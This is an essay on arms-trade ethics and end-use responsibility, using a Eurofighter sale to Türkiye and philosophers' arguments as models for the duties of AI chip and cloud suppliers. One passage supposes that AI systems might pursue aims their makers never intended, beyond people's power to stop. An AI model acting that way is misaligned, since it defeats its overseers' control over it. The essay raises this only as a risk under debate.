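# The ethics of the arms trade and end-use responsibility as a model for AI chip and cloud suppliers

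## How weapons and AI compute are sold, and what a seller can answer for

The arms trade is the sale of weapons, military equipment and related services, mostly by companies and governments in one country to governments in another. Philosophers, lawyers and officials have long argued about what sellers owe to the people the weapons may harm. End-use responsibility is the idea that a seller is at least partly responsible for what the buyer does with the goods. Governments have written a version of this idea into export laws, which require sellers to find out who will hold the goods and for what purpose. Whether a seller can meet every legal requirement and still do wrong is a separate question that people were asking before these laws existed.

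The same questions now come up about the companies that supply AI developers with processing capacity, known as compute. Training and running a large AI model takes enormous numbers of accelerators, chips built for that work, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, buy these chips or rent capacity from a cloud provider. If an AI system ever does great harm, the chip and cloud companies will have supplied something its makers could not have built it without. How closely their position resembles an arms manufacturer's depends partly on how the two trades work, so this section follows one sale of each kind.

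### A fighter jet, from contract to support

In October 2025 Türkiye agreed to buy 20 Eurofighter Typhoon combat aircraft from Britain. According to the UK Government's press release *20,000 UK jobs secured as Türkiye buys 20 Typhoon jets*, the deal is worth up to £8 billion, and workers in Britain will make 37% of each aircraft. Germany, Italy and Spain, the other partners in the Eurofighter consortium, make the rest. BAE Systems, the British arms manufacturer, does the final assembly at Warton in Lancashire.

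A consortium of four countries builds the Eurofighter, and every member must approve a sale, according to AFP's *Germany approves Eurofighter jet delivery to Turkey* (2025). Germany long refused to approve the sale to Türkiye. Bloomberg's *UK, Turkey Sign Eurofighter Deal After Germany Gives Nod* (2025) attributes the refusal to tension between Türkiye and Greece, while AFP attributes it to a clash between Berlin and Ankara over Israel's war in Gaza. Germany agreed in July 2025. The Greek newspaper To Vima, citing Der Spiegel, reported that Türkiye had pledged during the negotiations to use the jets strictly within its NATO commitments, which would rule out using them against Greece.

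That pledge, if the report is right, is an end-use promise, and it goes further than an ordinary buyer's. On the UK Government's *End-user and Stockist undertaking form (EUU)* (2025), an official of the buyer certifies that the buyer will use the items for the purposes it has described, will not use them in connection with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and will not pass them on for such weapons or in breach of an embargo. The form has no clause on the laws of war or on attacking a neighbour, though the buyer can write such a limit into its description of the use. The exporter submits the signed form with its licence application, according to the UK Government's *End-user undertaking (EUU) form guidance* (2025).

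An export licence is a government's permission to send controlled goods to a named destination or buyer. In Britain the Secretary of State for Business and Trade grants or refuses it. The Foreign Office advises on whether the buyer might use the goods for internal repression or in serious breach of the laws of war, and the Ministry of Defence advises on whether the goods might be used against British or allied forces. Refusals are fairly rare. The UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 10,414 standard individual export licences issued in 2025 and 501 refused. Including two smaller classes of licence, officials refused 508 applications. The risk of diversion, meaning goods reaching an unauthorised user or use, was among the reasons for 437 of those refusals.

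Britain recorded the Typhoon sale as a government-to-government export, a less usual route in which the Ministry of Defence can act as contracting agent between British industry and the foreign buyer. The same government therefore negotiates the sale, wants the jobs it brings and weighs its risks. Two days after the signing, members of parliament raised some of those risks with the defence minister, Luke Pollard, in the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *UK-Türkiye Typhoon Export Deal* (2025). One raised Türkiye's Russian-made S-400 air defences, which had led to its removal from the American F-35 programme. Another raised British-made arms in the hands of a militia in Sudan. Pollard said he was "comfortable" with the measures protecting the technology and that where ministers see a risk of diversion or unlawful use, "we do not grant those export licences". Officials reviewed more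 than 3,000 licences that year for the risk of diversion to Sudan, and the UK Government reported no evidence of British weapons or ammunition in use there.

Exporters also need permission to send parts and software. In March 2026 the business department reissued a standing licence for the Typhoon programme and added Türkiye to it. The UK Government's *Open General Export Licence Military Goods* (2026) allows exporters with an approved contract to send components, engines, software and ground equipment to Türkiye for maintenance. The goods must be for use by Türkiye or another government in the programme, and exporters may not ship them if they are meant for re-export outside a list of approved countries. The licence doesn't cover complete aircraft, so exporting the jets will need another legal basis. The minister can vary or withdraw the licence at any time. Britain rarely uses powers of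 this kind, but in 2025 it revoked four individual licences after Rwandan advances into eastern Congo.

The deliveries should run from 2030 to 2033 and include air-to-air and air-to-ground missiles, according to OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute. Under the agreement announced in BAE Systems' *New contract for training and support to Turkish Typhoon aircraft* (2026), the company will provide spares, simulators and training, followed by technical support for an initial three years from the aircraft's entry into service. The Royal Air Force will train ten Turkish instructor pilots and nearly a hundred maintenance trainers so that the Turkish air force can eventually do this work itself. From the first talks to the end of that support term, the sellers will have dealt with one named buyer for about a decade and had several chances to refuse.

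### An accelerator, from designer to AI lab

An AI accelerator passes through more hands than a weapon does, and faster. Nvidia, the Californian company that leads the market, designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Server makers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro build the chips into racks. Cloud providers buy the racks, install them in data centres and rent out time on them. A frontier AI lab may then train its models on rented machines that none of its staff have ever seen.

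Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of it. The Turkish jet contract, which OSW puts at $10.7 billion, equals about nine days of those data-centre sales.

More than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, $60.1 billion, came from "hyperscale" customers, the few firms that run the largest data centres. That breakdown comes from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing with the American securities regulator. The other $47.5 billion came from specialised AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Purchases by this second group had almost tripled in a year. Nvidia's newest system, a rack of 72 accelerators called the Vera Rubin NVL72, was by then shipping to CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure, Oracle's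 cloud and Nebius.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, long relied on Microsoft for computing capacity, and in 2025 it also signed large contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used Amazon and Google, and in November 2025 it agreed to buy capacity from Microsoft. The supply chain is sometimes shorter than Nvidia's, because Google and Amazon also rent out accelerators they design themselves. Unlike jet makers, which have never owned stakes in air forces, several of these suppliers own stakes in the labs they serve.

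The end user is obvious in the jet sale but less clear when a lab rents AI chips from a cloud provider. The term means whoever finally holds the goods, which in this case is the cloud provider. But the lab decides what the chips compute, and the lab's customers decide what to do with the finished model. The chip designer may have a contract only with the cloud provider and know little about the lab or its customers. The cloud provider is better placed to monitor and control use, because the chips stay in its own building. It can measure how heavily a customer uses them and cut that customer off, whereas a Typhoon belongs to Türkiye once BAE Systems has handed it over.

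### Selling to a rival state and selling to a lab at home

People who compare AI compute to arms may mean either of two quite different kinds of sale, and an argument that works for one can fail for the other.

Some sales of AI compute are exports to a rival state, at present usually American-designed accelerators going to China. These clearly resemble arms sales, because the goods cross a border, the seller's government controls them, and the fear is that the buyer's army or security services will use them against other people. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, a comparison that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects. Nvidia assumes no sales of data-centre compute to China in its forecast of about $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer.

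At other times they mean the sale of compute to a lawful lab in the supplier's own country, such as an American cloud provider's sale to an American lab. This sale involves no hostile government or export licence. The worry is that the lab's work may lead to a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. Terrorists might use a powerful model to make a biological weapon, for example, or AI systems might pursue aims their makers never intended, with people no longer able to stop them. Experts disagree widely about how likely either is.

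If a foreign buyer lies about a military purpose in an end-use promise, a careful check might catch the lie. But a domestic lab with no intention of building weapons could honestly sign the British form, and the danger would remain the same. Its supplier would need to know how carefully the lab works, which the form doesn't cover.

The Arms Trade Treaty, the main international agreement on arms sales, doesn't directly help with the domestic sale either, because according to its Secretariat it regulates international trade and doesn't cover weapons that stay within one country. A closer comparison, at least in law, is a gun maker whose products reach lawful buyers at home. The people at risk from an exported jet also usually live elsewhere, while a catastrophe of the kind described above could harm everyone, including the supplier, the lab and their neighbours.

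### What "responsible" means, and for whom

Responsibility can be causal, moral or legal. Suppose a firm rents a van to a man with a valid driving licence, and he drives it into a crowd. The firm is causally responsible in a thin sense, because its van was part of how the deaths came about. Whether it is also morally responsible, meaning that people can fairly blame it, depends on what its clerk knew or should have noticed. A clerk who had heard the man talk about the attack and still handed over the keys did wrong. The firm's legal responsibility depends on local law, under which a court might punish it, make it pay compensation, or do neither.

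A seller often bears one of these kinds of responsibility without another. An exporter who ships aircraft parts without a licence breaks the law even if the buyer only uses them for repairs, while an exporter with every licence in order may know that the buyer intends to bomb a village. For a company like Nvidia, causal responsibility alone is little guide, because its chips contribute to much of what AI labs do, harmless or otherwise. It is harder to determine what the company could foresee when it made the sale and what it could have done about it.

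The Arms Trade Treaty, which had 118 member states at the end of 2025, binds those states but places no direct obligation on arms companies such as BAE Systems. Each member must run a national control system and require authorisation before arms leave the country. It must also assess the risk that the buyer will use them in serious violations of international law, and act against diversion. The Arms Trade Treaty Secretariat notes that the treaty does not explicitly require any control after delivery, and only encourages a government to reassess an authorisation when it learns something new.

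A company's legal duties come from national law. Many are clerical, such as applying for licences, describing the user and the use truthfully, and keeping records. Others depend on what the company knows. Under the Typhoon maintenance licence, an exporter with grounds to suspect that its goods might be used in a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme may not ship them until it has made all reasonable enquiries and is satisfied that they will not be. Catch-all controls similarly require a licence for goods on no control list when the seller knows of a forbidden end use. British officials cited the military version of that control in 194 refusals in 2025. Rules of this kind fit compute better than rules written for fighter jets, since a hospital and a missile designer can use the same accelerator.

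A state can set one rule for every supplier under its jurisdiction, but when a single company refuses a customer, a competitor may take the order. The company may still know the customer far better than any official does, especially if it is a cloud provider running the customer's work in its own data centers. When the customer is a lawful domestic lab, no licensing officer will have reviewed the sale beforehand.

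## Whether selling weapons can be morally permissible

Some campaigners, including Britain's Campaign Against Arms Trade, want to abolish the arms trade. If they are right, BAE Systems would have done wrong by selling the Typhoons to any country, however carefully it chose the buyer. The political philosopher James Christensen, in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression* (2015), thinks the abolitionists are mistaken, because without the trade many people would have no protection against attack. He also thinks that anyone who defends the trade for this reason must reject many of the sales that governments now approve.

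### From a right to safety to a right to sell

Christensen starts from a right he expects nobody to deny, everyone's right to physical safety, which includes rights not to be assaulted, tortured, raped or killed. A state therefore has a duty to protect its people, and in any realistic situation it needs weapons to do so. Some states can't make enough weapons, or good enough ones, and have to import them. If no country sold weapons abroad, the people of those states would be at the mercy of any armed attacker. So these states may buy weapons, and since they can buy only if someone sells to them, some sales must be permissible.

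The argument so far covers only buyers that can't arm themselves. For most of the twentieth century, the largest exporters sold mainly to developed countries, most of which could presumably make their own weapons. Christensen uses ordinary trade economics to extend the argument to states that can. If a state may make its own weapons, it may also buy them from a country that is better placed to make them, and put its own workers to other uses.

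The premise most open to attack is that states need weapons at all. Christensen rejects worldwide disarmament because no state can bring it about, some might secretly keep their arsenals, and others could rearm later. He also doubts that many people would trust an allied government enough to leave their country's defence to it. Some object that arms companies profit from injustice. He replies that locksmiths and insurers do too, and that nobody wants to close them down. The comparison is imperfect because an aggressor can use the same missiles as its victim, whereas a burglar has little use for a lock.

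Christensen argues that because safety justifies the arms trade, it also limits what companies and governments may sell. He rules out landmines, which go on killing people long after a war ends, and nerve gas, which can drift far from the battlefield. Ammunition made with depleted uranium may belong with them. He also rules out selling any weapons to a regime that kills and injures its own people or attacks other countries. A state that arms such a regime makes its crimes easier and becomes complicit in them, which means it shares responsibility for them. Christensen thinks companies have the same duty as states not to arm these regimes, and that governments may force companies to comply.

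Pietro Maffettone's survey of the field, *Ethics and International Trade* (2024), follows this reasoning but notes that it doesn't settle whether to sell to governments that deny their people political freedom without threatening anyone's physical safety. An argument based only on the right to security gives a seller no obvious reason to refuse them.

### Arming an oppressive regime to protect people at home

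After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States sold many more weapons to governments that could help it fight terrorists. Christensen cites an analysis of 25 such countries. In 2006 the State Department reported serious abuses by the governments or security forces of more than half of them. Defenders of these sales can argue that a government's first duty is to its own citizens, and that it must arm an abusive regime if doing so keeps them safe.

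Christensen replies partly that anyone who makes this claim must show that the sale would make people at home safer, when it might instead help the terrorists to recruit. They must also show that citizens have a right to the extra safety. A wealthy mother in a quiet neighbourhood could make her child slightly safer by hiring a guard to patrol the house, but the child has no right to a guard. Citizens likewise have a right to adequate protection, but not to as much as their state could possibly provide. Even where they do have a right to more, the government must explain why it can't provide it in some other way. The Conversation's *Can selling weapons to oppressive and violent states ever be justified?* similarly argues that a sale is unacceptable if another available option would turn out better. Most other kinds of help also have the advantage that the regime can't use them as weapons.

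A government might meet all of these demands, for example by having good intelligence that an attack is coming and that only one unpleasant regime, properly armed, can stop it. Christensen argues that even then, a state's duty to protect its citizens extends only to morally permissible means. He imagines being stuck in traffic on the way to a close friend's wedding, able to arrive on time only by speeding and running red lights. He may not do so, and he does not wrong his friend by arriving late, because his only obligation was to set out in reasonable time and drive properly.

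Missing part of a wedding is far less serious than a terrorist attack. Christensen accepts that a driver carrying a man who will die without immediate treatment could take some risks that would otherwise be wrong, but says the driver must still take adequate care not to hurt anyone else. He then describes a mother who kills someone to get a heart for her child, who will die without a transplant. She does no more harm than she prevents, yet she obviously acts wrongly. He concludes that, except perhaps in the most extreme circumstances, it is impermissible to inflict certain serious harms on innocent people, even to save others from the same harms.

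As an example of sales that contribute to such harms, he gives those to Uzbekistan, which received large quantities of American weapons after 2001. The State Department's 2006 report described torture there as systematic, with methods that included suffocation and electric shock. The weapons gave the security forces more tools for violence and strengthened the state against dissidents and any foreign power that might have stepped in to protect them. The sales also showed the regime that the United States would keep cooperating whatever it did to its prisoners.

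The wedding case shows that a duty to protect people doesn't permit wrongdoing, but the two sides disagree about whether arming the regime is wrong. Christensen needs the heart case to establish that it is, but the mother differs from an arms seller in two ways. She kills the victim herself, and she needs the victim to die because she needs the heart. When a government arms Uzbekistan in return for help against terrorists, Uzbek officers do the torturing, and the government doesn't need anyone to be tortured. In both respects, the government is closer to the driver with the dying passenger.

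That doesn't make the sale permissible. The driver may create only a limited risk, whereas someone who arms a police force that routinely tortures creates a very large one. The torturer's free choice doesn't remove all of the seller's responsibility either. James Pattison, in *The Ethics of Arming Rebels* (2015), argues that when another person's decision comes between an act and its foreseeable harm, we may discount that harm somewhat but can't ignore it. He is writing about a supplier whose delivery prompts a rival to arm the other side, but the same reasoning applies to a buyer who misuses the goods. Pattison even thinks the presumption against supplying weapons should be stricter than the one against going to war. A state can train and court-martial its own soldiers, whereas a supplier depends on the judgment of people it barely controls.

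Christensen's conclusion is therefore well supported for a regime like Uzbekistan's. It is weaker where abuses are occasional, or where the goods, such as coastal radar, are of little use against civilians. The case is also less clear when an oppressive state faces real attackers. Pattison allows that arming rebels can be the lesser evil when nothing else would stop mass killing, and it's hard to see why the same reasoning could never justify arming an oppressive government.

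### Doubts about whether states need weapons

Pacifists reject an early step in Christensen's argument. If war is always wrong, a state can't fulfill its duty to protect people by preparing for one. The philosopher Ned Dobos, writing on OUPblog, reaches a similar conclusion. Although he accepts that some wars are just, he thinks states shouldn't keep armed forces to fight them.

Many people agree that shooting a murderous intruder may be justified, yet oppose keeping a gun at home for the purpose, because one family member may turn it on another or fire it needlessly. Armies, too, turn on the people they are supposed to protect. Dobos counts 232 successful coups in 94 countries since 1950. An army may also frighten a neighbouring country into attacking, and even decent governments that have paid for an army tend to look for ways to use it.

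Cécile Fabre, in *War, Duties to Protect, and Military Abolitionism* (2021), replies that people who can foresee having to rescue others must prepare for it. Someone who expects to face a drowning child one day, and could easily learn to swim, does wrong by not learning. Similarly, a country that expects to have to defend people needs an army before the attack comes. The duty lapses if the costs are excessive, and Fabre agrees that in countries prone to coups, the fear of one should weigh heavily.

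Her reply is convincing for stable democracies, but her concession matters to anyone selling weapons elsewhere. A government that oppresses nobody may still be a poor customer if its own officers are likely to overthrow it. Christensen notes the same difficulty with unstable but legitimate states, which may urgently need weapons but are also likely to lose them to whoever takes over.

In the Journal of Applied Philosophy, *The arms trade and the slave trade* (1999) raises the possibility that people will one day abhor arms sales as they now abhor the sale of slaves. The article accepts some use of force in self-defence, so the comparison doesn't depend on pacifism. It is a good warning against accepting a trade merely because it is legal and the economy depends on it, since people could once have said both about slavery. But the arms trade, unlike the slave trade, can have legitimate customers.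 Nobody can ever permissibly own a slave, while a country under air attack can fire a missile at the bombers without wronging anyone.

The philosopher John Forge wants to abolish weapons research, though not every arms sale. In a debate with Jai Galliott, *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), he argues that it is wrong to provide the means to harm without good reason to believe that this will prevent at least as much harm. Soviet factories that built tanks to fight the German invasion met that condition. Forge thinks weapon designers can't meet it, because others can reproduce a design at any time and place. In 1953, tanks of the same Soviet design helped to suppress an uprising in East Germany. Forge (2014) had already argued that appeals to defence and deterrence fail to justify weapons research because nobody can know what harm it will lead to in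 the future. Galliott would rather have conscientious designers stay in the industry and build limits into weapons, such as aborting a strike when the weapon recognises the Red Cross symbol.

### The sellers' conduct and the buyers' merits

Even if some arms sales are permissible, the sellers may behave badly. Edmund Byrne, in *Can Arms Be Sold Responsibly in the Global Market?*, judged the American arms industry by its effects on the environment and on people, its profitability and its use of political power, and concluded that it fails on all four. His evidence about harm to people mostly concerns small arms, which range from handguns to light mortars. According to one study he cites, fighters used only small arms in 46 of 49 major conflicts of the 1990s. He argues that the industry fails on profitability because it depends on public money, which companies usually win through lobbying and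 campaign donations instead of open competition.

Byrne also rejects the excuse that arms makers merely serve their government. He argues that they have too much influence over its policy and that American export controls have too many gaps, so he holds the companies themselves responsible for the foreseeable results of their sales. This is a good argument for regulating the industry more tightly, but it doesn't show that every sale is wrong, since a company that lobbies shamelessly may still sell to a buyer with a legitimate need for weapons.

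In *The Sniper and the Psychopath*, Duncan MacIntosh argues that the arms industry's selfishness can be useful. In his parable, a sniper has wounded one member of a platoon and shoots each comrade who tries to rescue him. The others could escape but can't bring themselves to leave him behind. A psychopath among them, who cares only about getting home, kills the wounded man, and the rest of the platoon gets away. When neither side in a long war is clearly right, an unscrupulous arms dealer might likewise end it by selling to whichever side can pay and so letting that side win. MacIntosh adds that the richer side will probably be the better society, because respect for rights and the rule of law tend to make countries rich.

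Pattison cites a study by Matthew Moore of 114 civil wars between 1946 and 2002, in which no rebel group received major conventional weapons without the government also getting arms from another source. Outside weapons generally led to more bloodshed and did not end the wars sooner. This doesn't refute MacIntosh, who is imagining a war between two states, but a dealer who will sell to anyone will presumably sell to the losing side too, once it can pay.

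Wealth is also a poor sign of virtue when it comes from natural resources. MacIntosh answers that evil regimes eventually lose power, though he admits he isn't sure how to define "eventually". He then offers two replies to anyone still worried about arming such a regime. He can insist that a truly evil society will be too poor to win, or concede that dealers should sell only to virtuous buyers, except where neither side is clearly in the right. The concession is more plausible, and it brings his position close to Christensen's.

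Rob Arnett, an American air force officer, draws criteria for judging arms buyers from just war theory, the tradition of thought about when going to war is justified. In *Ethics and Arms Sales* (The Strategy Bridge, 2016), he proposes that a buyer should have a competent government that cares for its citizens, a just cause, and the intention of securing a stable peace. The buyer should also have a reasonable chance of success, no acceptable alternative to force, and a willingness to use force proportionately.

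Arnett applies this to the United States' refusal in 2014 to sell Nigeria 21 Cobra attack helicopters. Nigeria wanted them to fight the Islamist group Boko Haram, which American officials also wanted defeated. But Nigeria's security forces had tortured and killed people with impunity, so in Arnett's view the country did not meet the requirement of a competent government. Officials also doubted that Nigeria could keep the helicopters flying.

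However, Arnett would apply his criteria only "whenever politically possible", and he cites the $30 billion sale of F-15 aircraft to Saudi Arabia as an example of the flexibility that governments need. If a government can set the criteria aside for its most valued customers, the criteria will mostly prevent sales that it had little interest in making.

### When a use is wrong for everyone

Christensen rules out selling landmines and nerve gas on a principle that also applies to items other than weapons. If it is impermissible for anyone to use an item, it is also impermissible to enable others to use it and to benefit from doing so. The use must be wrong "for agent-neutral reasons", meaning reasons that apply to everybody. A man who has promised his wife never to ride a motorcycle would do wrong by riding one, but only because of his own promise, so he may still sell one to his neighbour.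 He may not sell his neighbour nerve gas to release in a city, because it is wrong for anyone to release it there.

Maffettone also reasons that if nobody ought to use a weapon, nobody ought to make or sell it. Both philosophers allow a possible exception for nuclear weapons, which may prevent a war by deterring an attack even though using them would be wrong. Christensen suggests that a state could sell them only if it were reasonably sure the buyer would never use them.

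Most uses of an AI accelerator are harmless, so this principle can't rule out selling accelerators in general. It has to apply to a particular use. If a lab plans a training run that nobody could permissibly carry out, a supplier who knowingly provides the compute for it also does wrong.

Christensen's rule about oppressive and aggressive buyers may be enough to decide whether exports to a rival state are permissible, without considering the risks of AI research. If security services use accelerators to find dissidents and then torture them, they violate the right to security, and the company that supplied the accelerators is in much the same position as a company that armed Uzbekistan. An opponent of the export has to show that the buyer is oppressive or aggressive and that the accelerators would help it oppress or attack people. Rivalry alone isn't enough, because a state can compete with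 the United States without doing either. A defender has to show that the accelerators will stay in harmless uses, or that they would add little to the regime's power to hurt people.

A lawful domestic lab tortures nobody and doesn't want a catastrophe, but it might still impose a risk of one on everybody else. Whether its supplier does wrong depends on whether the lab is morally permitted to impose that risk. People put each other at some risk all the time, for instance by driving, and nobody thinks this is always wrong. A lab that hopes to speed up the search for new medicines might compare itself to the driver with the dying passenger. Its critics could answer that the driver endangers only a few streets for a few minutes, while the lab endangers the whole population, and that a more careful lab might find the same medicines without doing so.

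Forge's distinction between tanks and designs also applies to AI. Accelerators are like tanks because each one is in a single place and has limited capacity. A trained model is a file that other people can copy, so the lab's position is more like the weapon designer's. Anyone judging the lab's risk therefore has to consider what others could foreseeably do with a copy.

To show that the supplier acts wrongly, a critic must establish that no developer may impose a risk like this one, perhaps because it is too large or because a safer method is available. It wouldn't be enough that the lab had broken a pledge to stop training at a certain level of capability, because that pledge bound only the lab. Christensen's principle wouldn't apply to the supplier unless the training was also too dangerous for anyone to do. The critic must also show that the compute contributes substantially to the danger.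 Otherwise, the same reasoning would imply that the company that cleans the lab's offices acts wrongly too.

The supplier's defenders have to show either that the expected benefits and the lab's precautions make the risk acceptable, including to people who will never use the lab's products, or that the supplier has good grounds for confidence that the lab will not do the dangerous work. The second is much as Christensen would require of anyone selling nuclear weapons for deterrence. The lab's legal status and ability to pay are not enough. Because experts are so divided, neither side may be able to prove its case, and a supplier would then have to decide how much doubt about a customer to accept.

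## The argument that another seller would supply the buyer anyway

A supplier may dismiss its doubts about a customer on the grounds that a refusal would only send the customer to a competitor. In September 2014 the Hong Kong police fired tear gas supplied by a British firm at peaceful pro-democracy protesters. Campaign Against Arms Trade's *UK must end all tear gas sales to Hong Kong* (2014) counted six British licences for such sales since 2010, worth a total of £180,000. Philip Hammond, then foreign secretary, said the government did not condone the use of the gas. But according to a Guardian report archived by News Sniffer, he called the canisters a "legitimate export" and thought the complaint "a rather immaterial point", since the police "could buy CS gas from the US".

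Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument. Its defenders hold that a seller may arm even an outlaw state if the victims are no worse off than they would have been without the sale. Christensen uses "outlaw state" to mean a regime that oppresses its own people or attacks others. Unlike people who defend arming states that need to protect themselves, defenders of the inconsequence argument accept that the buyer might do wrong with the goods.

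### Glover on acts that make no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). People were then using the excuse to defend British arms supplies to apartheid South Africa, and a scientist offered a job in chemical weapons research could use it too. Glover's first worry is that it would excuse almost anything. Somebody would always have agreed to be chief torturer for the South African police, so by this reasoning nobody who took the post did wrong.

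Hardly anyone would accept that, yet Glover thought the argument very difficult to refute for people who, like him, judge acts by their consequences. He distinguishes it from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter, which he illustrates with 100 bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, rejects the same excuse in a case where a thousand people each turn up a machine that hurts a victim, each by a step too small for the victim to feel.

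A company that provides 1% of the compute for a dangerous project therefore can't excuse itself by saying that its share is small. Hammond's excuse is different because it relies on another seller stepping in. If one of Glover's bandits stays at home, the villagers keep 100 beans between them, but they lose those beans too if a substitute takes his place.

Glover responds to the argument that someone else would take the job by looking for side effects of refusing it. A scientist who turns down weapons work can do more useful research, and a refusal on principle may make such work slightly less respectable among colleagues. Small effects can also build on themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover calls these "spirals", and one exporter's withdrawal would start a spiral if it encouraged others to withdraw. But he admits that side effects won't always be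 enough to justify refusing, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job.

Many people would still say the scientist should refuse, because one should not do such things oneself. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come to rule the world, but not with his help. Glover admires people who live by it but thinks it can lead them to put their own moral purity above other people's lives. He tests the principle on a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers and offer to spare nineteen if a traveller, Jim, shoots one himself. If Jim refuses in order to preserve his integrity, nineteen people die whom he could have saved.

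A company that declines an arms order usually loses only money, so Glover's complaint applies less strongly to it. For example, Hong Kong's protesters would have been no worse off if Britain had not exported tear gas there.

### What the seller needs to know first

Hammond might have meant that the sale made no difference in the end, or that officials, when they approved it, had good reason to expect that it would make none. Christensen calls these the retrospective and prospective versions of the argument, and only the prospective one can guide a seller who is still deciding whether to sell.

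He shows why with the example of an exporter who has strong evidence that nobody else is offering the same weapons at the same price. The exporter sells anyway, and later learns that rivals were ready to supply them. The sale did no extra harm, but only by luck, and the exporter had gambled with other people's lives. Christensen also criticises an official who approves a harmless sale without looking at the evidence, even though the evidence would have been reassuring. People buy weapons in order to affect others, and they choose a supplier because it offers something its competitors don't. Officials should therefore presume that a sale to an outlaw state will make a difference until they have grounds to think otherwise.

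Those grounds are hard to establish, because the seller has to know how much the regime wants and when, whether rivals can deliver it in time, whether their governments might refuse a licence, and what they would charge. In July 2015, less than a year after the protests, Britain issued an open licence that let a firm sell Hong Kong unlimited quantities of tear gas and other riot-control equipment. Christensen points out that a government that doesn't know how much it has allowed to be exported can't plausibly claim to know that the sales changed nothing.

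An extra seller can make weapons cheaper, which lets a buyer with a fixed budget buy more. Suppose a regime has $80 million to spend and the only seller charges $10 million a unit. The regime buys eight. If a second seller enters and competition lowers the price to $8 million, the regime can buy ten, five from each seller. The second seller's entry has then added two units, even if that seller argues that the regime could have bought those five elsewhere. If the regime wants only eight, it saves $16 million, which it may spend on hospitals or on more police.

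The effect is smaller when more sellers are already competing. If a dozen firms already charge $8 million, one more hardly changes the price. The tear gas market was like this, if Hammond was right about the number of suppliers. Buyers of advanced fighter jets have far fewer sellers to choose from.

Some defenders of these sales add that it is better for an oppressive regime to buy from a democracy than from Russia or China, because a democracy might influence the regime and would keep the money from going to the other seller. In the example above, the first seller's revenue falls from $80 million to $40 million. Christensen conceded in his 2015 paper that this counts against his point about prices. But he also argued that a country such as the United States may have better weapons than its rivals, which would make the regime more effective at oppression. A country that sells to the regime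 also loses any chance of persuading others not to, though that loss is serious only if the other sellers might have listened.

### Profiting from harm that would happen anyway

Suppose a seller has correctly established that a sale will leave the victims no worse off. The philosopher Victor Tadros, whom Christensen cites, changes Williams's story to test whether that is enough to make an act permissible. The soldier now intends to kill only one villager, but if Jim kills the villager instead, the soldier will give him some jellybeans that would otherwise go to waste. Tadros thinks it is surely wrong for Jim to accept, although the villager dies either way. Anyone who agrees has to give up the claim that an act is permissible whenever it leaves the victims no worse off.

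Christensen notes that most arms sellers are not quite in Jim's position. Jim intends the death, as does the mother who kills for a heart, but an exporter doesn't need anyone to die, since it would keep its money even if rebels blew up the weapons the day after delivery.

Christensen therefore sketches an objection that doesn't depend on an intention to harm. The victims of an outlaw state are unlucky both because the regime abuses them and because several suppliers are willing to arm it. A seller who reasons as Hammond did treats this bad luck as a chance to make money, which is disrespectful. A funeral director also profits from bad luck, but by helping the bereaved, while the arms seller helps the abuser.

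This objection largely explains why Hammond's remark sounds so callous, and no one could rebut it with facts about prices or rival suppliers. But people who care only about consequences will ask who is worse off because of the disrespect. Christensen only sketches the objection and spends most of the paper on a reply such people could accept.

The reply distinguishes two kinds of seller. An unconditional seller will supply the regime whether or not the sale makes a difference, while a conditional seller will do so only when it expects the sale to make none. The conditional seller may care about the victims, but the victims can't know this. They see a foreign company supplying the tools used to abuse them and reasonably conclude that it thinks they don't matter. In *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, a shorter piece, Christensen compares this to an employer who rejects an applicant for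 good reasons but in a way that leads the applicant to reasonably infer racism. The applicant feels insulted whatever the employer intended. Christensen calls this hurt an "expressed harm".

Expressed harms add up even when physical harms may not. If Britain sells a regime a shipment of tear gas, the United States doesn't sell it that same shipment, but both can offer to, and each offer is a further insult. Britain has invited Bahrain, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia to its arms fair in London, and no other country's invitation replaces Britain's. A seller might cancel the insult by, for instance, giving a large share of the proceeds to the victims, but Christensen doubts that any government would do this.

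Christensen does not claim that expressed harm is decisive, and it probably carries less weight than he suggests. For most of the paper he assumes that the sale brings no additional benefits. Real sales usually bring some, if only jobs that would otherwise have gone to another country. If a contract kept a thousand people in work and left the regime no stronger, it is hard to believe that the insult would outweigh the jobs, particularly when many victims have never heard of the seller. A tenth offer presumably also hurts less than the first. A secret sale would insult nobody, but Christensen replies that openness is needed to expose corruption and prevent more serious harm.

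Expressed harm could therefore outweigh the reasons for a sale when those reasons are weak. In most such cases, a simpler objection is that the seller doesn't know that the weapons will make no difference.

### Whether Chinese chips replace American ones

For exports of accelerators to China, the inconsequence argument is that Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, or another Chinese company would fill any order Nvidia turned down. That claim was weak in 2025. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) put Huawei's output for the year at about 805,000 AI chips, well short of Chinese demand. Huawei did not plan to match the performance of Nvidia's H200, which Washington had just cleared for sale to China, until late 2027. Chinese developers used American hardware to train 100 of 103 models they created in 2024.

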